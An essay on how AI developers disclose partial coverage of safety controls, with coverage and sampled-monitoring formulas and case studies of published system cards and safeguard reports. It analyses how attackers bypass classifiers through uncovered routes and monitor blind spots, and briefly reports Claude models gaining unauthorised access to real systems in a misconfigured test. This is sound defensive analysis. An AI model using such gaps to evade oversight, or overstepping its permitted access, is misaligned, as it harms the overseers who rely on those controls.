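# How partial deployment of safety controls should be disclosed in AI safety claims

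## Safety controls, safety claims and the documents that state them

AI developers publish statements about how safe their models are. A common one is something like "our model is protected by classifiers", meaning that other programs check the model's inputs and outputs and block whatever looks dangerous. Such a statement can be true and still give a customer or regulator little information, because it doesn't specify which model is protected, whose traffic passes through the classifiers, which harms they screen for, or how long they have been running.

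In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, which *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes as a model "made safe for general use". When a user asked about certain topics, Fable 5's safeguards passed the question to a weaker model, which happened on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, with the safeguards lifted in some areas. In August Anthropic revised Fable 5's biology safeguards, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology questions went to the weaker model in Anthropic's own tests. So "safe for general use" described the model as released under one name with one set of safeguards, and those safeguards changed within two months.

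A safety control, or safeguard, is a measure meant to prevent or detect harm from an AI system. A safety claim is a statement by the system's developer, or by a company that deploys it, that the system is safe or protected in some respect. Coverage is the set of models, users, products, harms and periods for which a control actually operates.

### The main controls

In refusal training, the developer trains the model to decline dangerous requests or to answer them only in general terms. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this training alone produced safe answers 92% of the time on difficult prompts from testers with doctorates in fields relevant to biosafety. Other controls have to deal with the remaining 8%. Because the training changes the model itself, it applies wherever the model is deployed. Its main weakness is the jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's restrictions.

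A blocking classifier is a separate model that scans inputs and outputs in real time and stops those it rates as harmful. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company built its version by writing down which uses it prohibits, which are borderline and which are plainly fine, generating artificial examples of each, and training language models on them. OpenAI uses two stages. A fast classifier picks out anything to do with biology, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the answer may go to the user. On a deliberately hard test set, the second stage caught 84% of the hazardous material, and about a third of what it flagged was harmless. Classifiers use computing power on each request they check and get in the way of legitimate biologists, so a company has reasons to run them narrowly. Unlike refusal training, a classifier protects only the traffic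 that the company routes through it.

Offline monitoring happens after the exchange. Slower systems, sometimes with human reviewers, search past conversations for misuse and for jailbreaks that got past the classifiers. The analysis can be more thorough because no user is waiting for a reply. The company cannot take back an answer the user already has, but it can repair the classifier or ban the account. Anthropic adds that its monitoring is subject to retention and privacy constraints. These limit what the monitoring can find, since a company cannot review a conversation it did not keep.

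Access rules set who may use which version of a model. Anthropic does not apply certain classifier actions to some organisations it has vetted. OpenAI announced a programme that would give approved life scientists detailed answers to dual-use questions (those where the same knowledge serves medicine and weapons) while still blocking requests for help with weaponisation. Such deliberate exclusions are exemptions, and they are often sensible because some legitimate users, such as vaccine laboratories, need software that will discuss viruses.

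Other controls protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model on private machines without the company's classifiers, and can train it to stop refusing requests. Anthropic counted more than 100 security controls for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. One requires two people to authorise access to the weights. Another limits the rate at which data can leave the secure systems, which slows the theft of files as large as the weights.

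Developers combine these measures because each one lets some attacks through. This approach, called defence-in-depth, helps, but less than one might hope. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the evidence with advisers from 30 countries, found that sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time. Defence-in-depth also gives its full protection only where every layer is present. If a customer's traffic skips the classifier, only the refusal training and any later monitoring remain.

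### The documents and their readers

Claims about these controls appear in several kinds of document, and a reader may need more than one to find out what a control covers.

A system card is the report on tests, risks and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model (Google DeepMind and xAI call theirs model cards). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 gives the company's judgement of how far the model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, the model's results on hacking tasks, and its responses to harmful requests. Cards also change after publication, so the date of the version matters. Within a month of releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) had added a note about revised evaluations and an appendix on a new line of agents to the model's card.

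A safety framework is a company's published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. It sets out in advance what the company will do if a model turns out to be dangerous, whereas the card reports on a model that exists. Anthropic's framework, for example, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background to make or obtain, and then use, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the research organisation METR, lists twelve companies with such policies. All twelve policies include safeguards on deployment, eleven include security for model weights, and only nine define capability thresholds. Publication used to be voluntary, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Google DeepMind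 also publishes separate reports on how particular models stand against its framework, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025).

A risk report periodically describes the risk from all of a company's models together, including those that only its own staff use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on unreleased models, the dates that such reports cover and the monitoring of internal use, none of which fits easily into a card about one product. Finally, many companies' websites have a trust page for business customers, which lists security certificates and audits such as SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls.

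Trust pages are for the people who approve purchases, while frameworks and cards are read mainly by officials, researchers and a few dedicated outsiders. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a blog review of one such card, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has reviewed so many that he now concentrates on what is new. Most other people get the contents second hand. When Bengio and colleagues wrote that three leading developers had reported stronger protections, they cited the companies' own cards. If a company leaves a limit out of its card, the briefing a minister reads will probably omit it too. Readers also cannot assume that anyone has checked the claims. The survey by Bengio and colleagues cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which disclosed their full methods or systematically tested whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes.

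### Two ways to argue that a model is safe

In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the AI Lab Watch blog on companies' safety practices, makes a distinction that covers most safety claims. A developer can show that a system lacks dangerous capabilities, or that it is safe even if it has them.

The first argument rests on tests in which the developer tries to get the model to do the dangerous thing, preferably with its safeguards off. If a model with no restrictions cannot give a would-be bioterrorist meaningful help, that conclusion holds for every customer and product, whether or not a classifier is running. But the tests can miss abilities that a cleverer prompt or some extra training may bring out, so OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do. The argument also gets harder to make as models improve.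 Anthropic has found that the closer a model comes to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it.

In the second argument, the developer accepts that the model has, or may have, the capability and argues that the safeguards contain it. This requires an account of who might do harm and how, and evidence that the controls stop them. Some developers present this as a safety case, a structured argument with supporting evidence of a kind long used in aviation and nuclear engineering. However good the evidence that the controls are robust, the argument also depends on their being switched on. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states this condition in its main claim: "In the presence of these safeguards, users cannot cause severe harm" by the routes that OpenAI had identified.

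### The change of 2025

On biological weapons, the leading companies relied on the first argument until the spring of 2025. Stein-Perlman thought at the time that their published test results did not support it. Four of the companies then switched to the second argument over about three months.

Anthropic went first, in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3, with blocking classifiers and tighter security. It had judged an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below its CBRN threshold to need only the baseline protections, chiefly refusal training and defences against opportunistic theft. Opus 4 did clearly better on the relevant tests, and some outside testers told the company that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried before. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was over the threshold, but it could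 no longer rule that out. Anthropic also tested Claude Sonnet 4 and judged that model to be nowhere near the threshold, so even within one generation, classifiers protected some Claude models and not others.

OpenAI followed on July 17 with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code for its user. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided as a precaution to treat it as if it could. Three weeks later it took the same precaution with gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning model within GPT-5. This was also the first model OpenAI treated this way to be offered through its API, which outside developers use to build their own products. API access put another layer of companies between OpenAI and the people typing the prompts.

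Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025) reports that the model had enough technical knowledge in some CBRN scenarios to set off an early warning, and that the company needed further study to determine whether it had reached the threshold itself. In the meantime, Google DeepMind added mitigations based on an internal safety case. The public description of these mitigations is only a short table with entries such as usage monitoring and account enforcement.

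xAI, the last of the four, was blunter about capability. The *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 44 to 47%, depending on the product, on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, compared with 38% for human experts. On a virology test, it scored 60 to 71%, compared with 22% for the experts. In response, xAI reported narrow filters for biological weapons "across all product surfaces", along with filters for chemical weapons. The card is dated August 20, but Grok 4 had been out since July, and xAI did not say when it turned the filters on.

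Three of these companies were saying "we cannot rule it out", which is a weaker statement than "it can". The difference matters little to the logic of their safety claims. Once a company stops asserting that its model is incapable, its safety claim depends on its safeguards, so where they run becomes part of the claim. Suppose a classifier checks 95 of every 100 requests. The other five would not matter if the model could not help with a weapon, but if it might be able to, they matter a great deal, and probably more than the 5% suggests, because a person who wants a weapon will look for a way to avoid the classifier.

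Stein-Perlman raised the problem almost at once, when he reviewed the four companies' claims in late August 2025. He thought that some of the safeguards against misuse looked adequate if enabled, but that it was unclear whether the companies kept them running all the time. He found others opaque. He credited OpenAI and especially Anthropic with decent evidence that their classifiers were robust, but complained that Google DeepMind had not even specified that it used classifiers to block bad outputs and that xAI had not explained what its "filters" were. This is one reader's judgement of published documents, not evidence that any company had switched its safeguards off. It may also be a little hard on OpenAI, which had written that its protections covered all production traffic for ChatGPT agent and for the GPT-5 reasoning models it named. Critics of system cards had mostly questioned the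 quality of the tests, so his complaint about whether the controls were on was new.

By late 2026, developers openly rely on safeguards when they release the leading models. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company offers a single underlying model both as Claude Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone with strong biology and cybersecurity protections, and as Claude Mythos 5.2, which is available to organisations that apply. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at its "Critical" level of hacking ability, released with strengthened protections.

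## What it means for a control to cover part of a system

Anthropic offers one underlying model as both Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and whether that model has strong biology safeguards depends on which product the customer has. Product is one of at least seven dimensions that matter in practice when a control is partial. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 had limits along all of them except share of traffic, for which the example comes from OpenAI.

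- Model: Claude Opus 4 had blocking classifiers, and Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, did not.
- Type of harm: Anthropic at first aimed the classifiers only at biological weapons, although the capability threshold behind them covers all CBRN weapons.
- Product or platform: the classifiers worked consistently on Anthropic's own and third-party platforms, but offline monitoring had some technical differences between them.
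- Class of user: vetted organisations could get exemptions from some classifier actions, and Anthropic went on monitoring their use.
- Type of attacker: the security around the weights was there to stop thieves without a state behind them, and that same month Anthropic amended its policy so that the standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders either.
- Share of traffic: OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents left out less than 0.1% of their traffic, according to IT Brief UK.
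- Time: Anthropic reserved the option of turning the protections off again if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

A control protects against a request only if the request falls within its coverage on every dimension. The biology classifier on Opus 4 did nothing about a biology question put to Sonnet 4, and it was not built for a chemical weapons question put to Opus 4. So the claim "our classifiers run on every platform" can be true and still leave most of the coverage unstated. Share of traffic differs from the other six dimensions because it measures only how much a control leaves out, while the others identify what it leaves out.

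### Coverage and effectiveness

Coverage is where a control runs, and effectiveness is how well it works there. The distinction is familiar from computer security. FAIR Institute's *FAIR Controls Analytics Model (FAIR-CAM)* (2025), a standard for measuring how far controls reduce risk, rates each control on capability, coverage and reliability. An antivirus program's capability is its ability to detect malware. A firewall on only some internet-facing servers has limited coverage, however good the firewall is. Reliability is the likelihood that the control works consistently when needed. Effectiveness, as defined here, includes both capability and reliability.

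The standard is a little loose in counting places where a control is "absent or ineffective" as gaps in coverage. It seems better to distinguish absent controls from weak ones, because the remedies differ. A company can switch on an absent classifier, but a weak one needs more training.

Most published evidence about AI safeguards is about how well they work. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a public challenge in which 339 people got past a set of classifiers on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons. Only four of them got answers to all eight, taking about 50 hours on average. This is decent evidence that the classifiers are hard to beat, but it doesn't apply to a route where the classifiers do not run, because they don't slow anyone down there.

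A simple model makes the point more exact. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues treat safeguards as a source of delay. Suppose that a would-be attacker needs answers to r dangerous requests and would put Q requests a day to an unguarded model. The work then takes r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r), the time the attacker spends evading them to get r answers. If p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t days, then

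p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q).

The attacker reaches the same chance of success later, and this delay reduces risk because some attackers give up first. On an uncovered route, E(r) shrinks to the time it takes to find that route, which does not grow with the number of requests and falls close to zero once somebody has described the route publicly.

### Exemptions and gaps

An exemption is an exclusion that the company chose and knows about. A coverage gap is a place where the company believed or implied that a control was running when it was not. The two can look identical in the traffic, since in both cases requests reach the model without the control.

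A set of incidents from the summer of 2026 included a deliberate exemption from one control and an accidental gap in another. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems while a third party was testing their hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were exempted from their cyber safeguards because an evaluator cannot measure what a model can do while a classifier is stopping it. The gap came from a misconfigured test environment, which gave the models internet access although they had been told they had none. In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test.

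The exemption made the gap more serious because, with the classifiers off, Anthropic had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which failed. A developer that exempts traffic from a control therefore needs to explain what protects that traffic instead.

An exemption can also become a gap when it spreads beyond its purpose. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers for contractors. If a company knows about an exemption but publishes a claim that implies there is none, a customer who relies on the claim is in the same position as if the company had made a mistake.

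### Designed, deployed and verified coverage

Designed coverage is where the company plans to run a control, and deployed coverage is where the control actually runs. Verified coverage is the part of deployed coverage where someone has evidence that the control is running and working. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* contains a similar division. It advises developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and against which attackers, list the safeguards they plan to use, collect evidence that these are sufficient, and then reassess them regularly.

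A control's actual coverage can differ from its planned coverage for mundane reasons. FAIR Institute's *5 Key Insights from FAIR-CAM on Analyzing Effectiveness of Cybersecurity Controls* gives the example of out-of-date anti-malware software, which is still present but no longer works as intended. A control can also cover more than intended. Anthropic found that its classifiers often stopped people looking up single, commonly available facts about weapons, which it had not intended.

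Verified coverage is usually the smallest of the three. In Anthropic's public challenge, for example, the classifiers were earlier versions trained to block questions about chemical weapons, whereas the classifiers on Opus 4 at launch targeted biological weapons. The launch classifiers were also smaller and tuned to raise fewer false alarms, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust than the results implied. The 50 hours from the challenge therefore should not be read as a property of the launched system. Anthropic had also tested near-final versions, so the challenge was not its only evidence.

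Clymer and colleagues make both steps explicit in their safety case. Their hypothetical developer has to show that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for the deployed ones, and that the deployed ones will stay in place throughout. Their evidence for the second claim is thin. It consists of the developer's procedural commitments and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both motivated and able to remove the safeguards. It doesn't address the developer's own mistakes, which caused the contractor gap.

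Verification therefore needs records from the running system. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) argues that controls support a reliability claim only when records show how the system operated and whether each control worked. An accurate audit conclusion may also become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the software around it or its users change, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions fail. By that standard, "we verified that the classifier covers all API traffic" is incomplete without a date.

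### Why a percentage needs a denominator

Suppose a company runs a classifier on 98% of its traffic, so 20,000 of every million requests skip it. (The numbers from here to the end of the part on sampled monitoring are illustrations, except where a named source reports them.) Suppose also that 100 of the million requests are attempts to do serious harm. If these are spread evenly, about two of them skip the classifier. If the attackers have noticed the uncovered part and send half of the attempts through it, 50 skip the classifier. The company can truthfully report 98% coverage in either case, but the classifier checks about 98 of the harmful attempts in the first case and 50 in the second.

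There is seldom good reason to assume that risk is spread evenly between the traffic a control covers and the traffic it misses, because traffic usually escapes a control when something about it is unusual. For example, IT Brief UK reported that the small share of traffic outside OpenAI's internal monitoring consisted mainly of custom or local setups. Such setups may be more or less dangerous than the rest.

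The percentage covered also depends on what is counted. An AI agent working overnight might make thousands of requests in one session, so a control that skips a few such sessions could cover 99% of sessions but a much smaller share of requests. Measuring the share of risk covered would require counting harmful attempts, weighted by how much harm each could do. No company can count these directly, because it doesn't know about the attempts it missed. A traffic percentage is a substitute, and whoever quotes it should say what was counted and what kind of traffic the control doesn't cover.

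The effect on protection is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of harmful attempts that arrive where the classifier runs, and s the share of those that it stops. The classifier stops a·s of all harmful attempts, so the share that gets past it is

1 − a·s.

If a classifier covers 98% of attack attempts (a = 0.98) and stops 95% of those it covers (s = 0.95), it stops 93.1% of all attempts (a·s) and 6.9% get through. If attackers learn of the gap and coverage falls to 50%, 52.5% get through, even though the classifier hasn't changed. The share that gets through, 1 − a·s, equals (1 − a) + a(1 − s), where the first term is the attempts that never reached the classifier and the second is those it missed. These terms are 2% and 4.9% in the first case and 50% and 2.5% in the second, so nearly all the attempts that get through in the second case never reached the classifier.

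| Share of harmful attempts arriving where the classifier runs (a) | Get through if s = 0.95 | Get through if s = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.98 | 6.9% | 3.0% |
| 0.50 | 52.5% | 50.5% |

Increasing the share of attackers a classifier stops from 95% to 99% is well worth doing when almost all of them encounter it, but if half bypass it, the improvement stops only two percent more of all attackers.

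Risk modellers use the same arithmetic elsewhere. CRML's *Control effectiveness*, part of the documentation for a language for writing risk models, multiplies a control's effectiveness by its coverage and by whether it is running at the time, then subtracts the product from one. The result is only a rough guide. *Control Physiology* simulated ransomware attacks on a hospital 1,000 times, with staff and controls interacting, and got an overall efficacy about 17% away from what the FAIR formula gives. Similar errors can be expected in AI misuse because the attackers who find the uncovered route are probably also the more skilled ones, so a and s are not independent. "Get through" here means only that an attempt gets past this one control. Refusal training, if the model has any, may still stop it.

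### Sampled monitoring

Monitoring after the fact often covers only a random sample of conversations, which makes it partial by design. Let p be the share of events that the company samples and r the detector's recall, meaning the share of harmful events that it recognises when it sees them. The chance of catching any one harmful event is p·r, and the chance of missing it is 1 − p·r. If there are n events and each is caught or missed independently of the others, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p·r)^n. The chance of at least one detection is therefore

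1 − (1 − p·r)^n.

Suppose the company catches 80% of the harmful events it samples (r = 0.8). If it samples 5% of all events, it has a 4% chance of catching a single harmful event and about a 56% chance of catching at least one of twenty. If it samples 25%, those chances rise to 20% and about 99%. A person would have to make 74 attempts at the lower sampling rate, or 14 at the higher one, for the company to have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

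Repeated attempts greatly increase the chance of detection here only because we assume that each attempt is sampled and detected independently. That assumption can fail in at least two ways. First, the detector may have a blind spot. A recall of 0.8 might mean that it catches four attackers in five every time and never catches the fifth, who has found a phrasing it doesn't recognise. Twenty attempts at 25% sampling then give about an 80% chance of detection, not 99%, and further attempts cannot raise it above 80%. Second, the company may sample accounts instead of messages. Either all twenty events from an account are then in the sample or none are, so at a 5% sampling rate the chance of detection is about 5%, not 56%.

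Anthropic's August 2026 risk report contains a related argument about models that might themselves act against the company. Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases it in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) as the claim that a model would have to think about its plan so much that it would get caught at least once. He is sceptical, partly because he doubts that such plans would look different from the lesser misbehaviour that monitors already detect and the company tolerates. In terms of the formula, recall (r) could be much lower for the events that matter most than on test data, and a large n does not help much if r is near zero.

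Even where the formula holds, it gives the chance of detection, not the chance of preventing harm. If the detector first fires on the twelfth event, eleven have already happened. That may be tolerable for the threat Anthropic concentrated on, a person without expertise who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months, because the company can ban the account partway through. Anthropic concedes that it protects less well against threats that require only a little guidance. Similarly, the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example allows itself a month to respond to a new attack, and the simulated risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable level. They leave harms that happen much faster as an open question. One missed event may be enough to cause such a harm, so sampling is a poor substitute for blocking.

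### Three hard cases

Coverage has to be stated for a function of a control (blocking, alerting or recording), not for a piece of software. Suppose a classifier runs on every request to every model but only writes its verdict to a log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes controls that prevent a failure from those that detect a failure under way and limit the damage, and treats logging as a foundation on which other controls depend. On this division, the classifier has full coverage as a logging control and none as a blocking control. It has coverage as a detection control only if a person or program reads the log and can act on it. Otherwise, p in the sampling formula is zero. The statement "our classifiers run on all traffic" is true even though the classifier blocks nothing, and it would be true whether or not anyone read the log.

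A second company runs its blocking classifier on every public product but on none of its internal ones. It can soundly claim that the classifier covers its public products, but not that it covers its models, since staff and the company's own AI agents use them too. Brundage and colleagues argue that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it, and they use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions drawn by treating one part of an organisation as if it were the whole. Internal use may involve fewer people, but it can involve stronger models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August risk report described a model that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company meant to keep for internal use. Internal use may need a different control, though, because the larger worry there is often an agent with access to company systems, for which containment and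 monitoring are more relevant than a filter for biology questions. After its summer incidents, Anthropic extended offline monitoring to most of the internal agent use that was not yet monitored this way. Leaving internal use out is an exemption if the company decided to do so and a gap if nobody had considered it.

The hardest case, I think most readers would agree, is the old model.

Suppose a company puts classifiers on its newest model but keeps selling last year's model without them. The newest model is fully covered, but an attacker can choose whichever is more useful, the new model with classifiers or the old one without. The classifiers therefore deny the attacker only the dangerous capability that the new model adds over the old one. That difference is small if the old model is nearly as dangerous, regardless of its age. Anthropic had judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet far enough below its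 threshold to do without classifiers, and if that judgment was right, adding classifiers to that model would have made little difference.

The company might argue that withdrawing last year's model would change little because attackers have other options. Bengio and colleagues found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The argument may well be correct, but it concerns how much risk the company adds to the world and doesn't support the claim that its models are protected. A document that covers several models can at least distinguish between them. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, lists the mitigations for models under its baseline standard separately from those for models under the stricter one.

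### When partial coverage is the right design

Full coverage is not always better. On a model that cannot help with a weapon, classifiers have drawbacks and no benefit. Clymer and colleagues call the argument that a model lacks the dangerous capability an "inability" case. If that case is sound for a small model, leaving the classifier off is good engineering.

Anthropic acknowledges that its own standard could be read as requiring more comprehensive coverage, or a higher level of assurance, than it provided. It rejects that reading with a broader argument that guarding against every unlikely path to harm would be a burden out of proportion to the benefit. This is reasonable, but it depends on the company's estimate of which paths are unlikely, and attackers can make a path more likely by moving to it because it has less protection.

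This suggests that leaving part of a system uncovered is defensible if the model there is too weak to be of much use to an attacker, if the company vets users so that attackers cannot easily get in, or if another control does the same job. A low share of traffic is not enough to justify the gap. For example, leaving 2% of traffic uncovered is not defensible if it goes to a capable model that anyone with a credit card can use, while leaving 60% uncovered may be defensible if it all goes to a weak model.

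Which parts of a system need a control can change as models improve. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework that requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for systems that reach "High" capability, and also during development for systems that reach "Critical" capability. Under such a rule, an internal model that needed no safeguards at one capability level needs them at the next, even if its users and share of traffic stay the same. A company that leaves a control off because a model is weak is also making a claim about the model's capability, and that claim's reliability depends on the quality of the tests supporting it.

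## How safeguard reports and system cards state what is covered

Developers often disclose that a control is partial, but far fewer people read a limit in a footnote than a claim in a headline. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, for example, it stated many of the limits on its new safeguards, but spread them across a web announcement and the abstract, body and footnotes of a longer report.

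### The ASL-3 report of May 2025

The report describes how Anthropic put its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections into effect, which include deployment measures against misuse and security measures against theft of the model weights. "ASL-3" refers to these protections and is not a rating of how dangerous the model is. Anthropic explained in the announcement that its policy lets it release a model under a higher standard even when it isn't sure the model needs it, as it did with Opus 4.

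In the abstract, Anthropic names Opus 4 as the first model it released under ASL-3. It discusses Claude Sonnet 4 in a footnote to a sentence about outside testers' views of Opus 4. The footnote describes Sonnet 4's improvements as "more modest" and says they "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern". This is a finding about capability, and readers have to infer from it that Sonnet 4 kept the baseline protections. A business that had bought "Claude" and used both models would want to know this, but probably would not look for it in that footnote.

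It is harder to tell which harms are covered. Anthropic's announcement discusses the deployment measures only in terms of CBRN weapons, and describes classifiers that "block a narrow class of harmful CBRN information". In the report, a footnote to the sentence introducing the classifiers reads "Initially they are focused exclusively on biological weapons". The company was considering extending them to "some other CBRN threats", so even the extended version might have left some out. The announcement's wording is literally true, since information about biological weapons is CBRN information and "narrow" implies some limit. But I think most readers would take a narrow class to mean the most dangerous material on all four types of weapon, not the material on one of them.

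The mismatch matters most in Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic says it believes its measures make it robust to persistent attempts to misuse the model's "CBRN-related capabilities". Those capabilities span four types of weapon, but the control that Anthropic calls central to its deployment protections covered only one. The conclusion could still be right, because Opus 4 also had refusal training for the other three types, and biological weapons may be by far the most serious of the four for an attacker who depends on a chatbot. That depends on which threats Anthropic had prioritised, and it deliberately withheld those details to avoid encouraging misuse. Withholding them is sensible, but it makes the scope statement hard to use, because the classifiers block information "relevant to our threat model" and outsiders do not know what the threat model contains.

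Anthropic also aimed its measures mainly at universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that reliably get past both the model's own training and the classifiers around it. The attackers it had in mind need many answers, so a jailbreak that works once is much less useful to them than one that works every time. Anthropic therefore set aside non-universal jailbreaks and single facts that anyone can look up. It also worried less about jailbreaks that badly degrade the model's answers, since those answers are unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

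In both documents, Anthropic's example of a single fact is the chemical formula of sarin, a nerve agent. This choice is slightly unfortunate because a reader who sees a chemical weapon offered as the exception will assume that the rule covers harder questions about chemical weapons, yet Anthropic had not aimed the launch classifiers at them. The announcement says the measures "may incidentally" stop such simple questions anyway, while the report says they "often do".

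The protections were also provisional. Anthropic said so in the announcement, the abstract and the body, so its placement of this limit is hard to fault. But it did not give a date in any of these passages by which it would decide whether to keep the protections, so a customer reading them a year later could not tell whether the classifiers were still on.

The table shows what a careful reader of each text would believe.

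| | Main text of the announcement | Abstract of the report | Body and footnotes of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which model has the new protections? | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4; Claude Sonnet 4 did not come near the threshold |
| What do the classifiers block? | A narrow class of CBRN information | A narrow class of harmful information, type not stated | Information about biological weapons only, at first |
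| Which attacks do the measures address? | Universal jailbreaks, not single facts | Universal jailbreaks relevant to "key threat models" | Universal jailbreaks, not single facts; details of the priority threats withheld |
| Are the protections permanent? | No, Anthropic may remove or adjust them | No, Anthropic may turn them off | No, Anthropic may return to the baseline |

When Opus 4 launched, no classifier was in place to stop someone from using it to work towards a chemical weapon. Anthropic discloses this in the footnotes, which identify refusal training and monitoring as the relevant safeguards. The announcement's main text would lead a reader to think that a classifier did cover chemical weapons, and the abstract doesn't name any type of weapon.

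Anthropic disclosed the limits in a report linked from the announcement, and a reader who read the footnotes would have had an accurate picture. But far more people read announcements than footnotes, and writing "biological" instead of "CBRN" would have made the main text accurate without making it longer.

The body also states that, before the launch, Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for jailbreaks in the new classifiers while they were guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model released under the baseline standard. Anthropic later moved the programme to Opus 4. Some of the early evidence about the classifiers therefore came from a model outside their public coverage. This is a reasonable way to test classifiers before their intended model is released, but the results apply to Opus 4 only if the two models behave similarly behind them.

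### Which models a document covers

Anthropic's report covered one release, but OpenAI and Google now publish so many models, variants and updates that a reader may struggle to find the document that applies. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes a card for GPT-6 Cyber, an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card for GPT-6.1 Terra, and an October 2026 update on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gained an appendix on Sol and Luna 19 days after publication, and the appendix on OpenAI's new agents, called "dots", a week later. A reader who wants to know which safeguards apply to Sol might therefore need the Astra card, the appendix on Sol and Luna, and the October update.

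OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes its main findings. OpenAI determined that both GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, but only Astra meets the High threshold for AI self-improvement. These findings are clear about which model is dangerous in which way. OpenAI then writes that it has applied "our strongest safeguards yet" to both, without specifying whether the two models have the same safeguards. Readers may well ask this, since the models differ on a threshold, and they have to go to the card's chapter on safeguards for an answer.

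Safeguards can differ between models in the same family. The security company NeuralTrust's summary of protections on the earlier GPT-5.6 models lists activation classifiers. These monitor a model's internal activity while it writes and can pause the answer for a further check. The summary describes them as new for two of the models, Sol and Terra. To be precise, a claim that "GPT-5.6 has activation classifiers" would need to name those two models.

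A similar problem arises with Google's model families. Google published its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) in October. In November it released Carbon, another model of the same generation, to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). The safeguards described for Argon may well run on Carbon too, but the report is evidence only about Argon.

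In 2025 Google told Fortune that it would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that Google might then publish no separate results for versions trained further for, say, coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model. The objection seems right for refusal training, which further training can weaken. It applies less to a blocking classifier, since the company can put the same one in front of every version, but if it does, it needs to say so in the report. Some models get no report. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". That may have been a fair judgement of the risk, but it left customers with no report in which to look up the model's safeguards.

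### Harms, users and products

Companies usually organise their statements about harms around the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. For example, the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists the misuse risks in the April 2026 version of Google's framework as CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Argon report assesses CBRN and cybersecurity risk separately, and its mitigations chapter covers model training, safeguards that act while the model is answering, monitoring after launch, and trusted access. Readers have to match the mitigations to the risk assessments to find out whether a given safeguard addresses a given harm. For a shorter account, they can read Google DeepMind's model cards, which summarise its evaluation results and mitigation plans, or a blog post by Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and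 safely*. Google's readers, like Anthropic's in 2025, may therefore get different amounts of detail depending on which documents they read.

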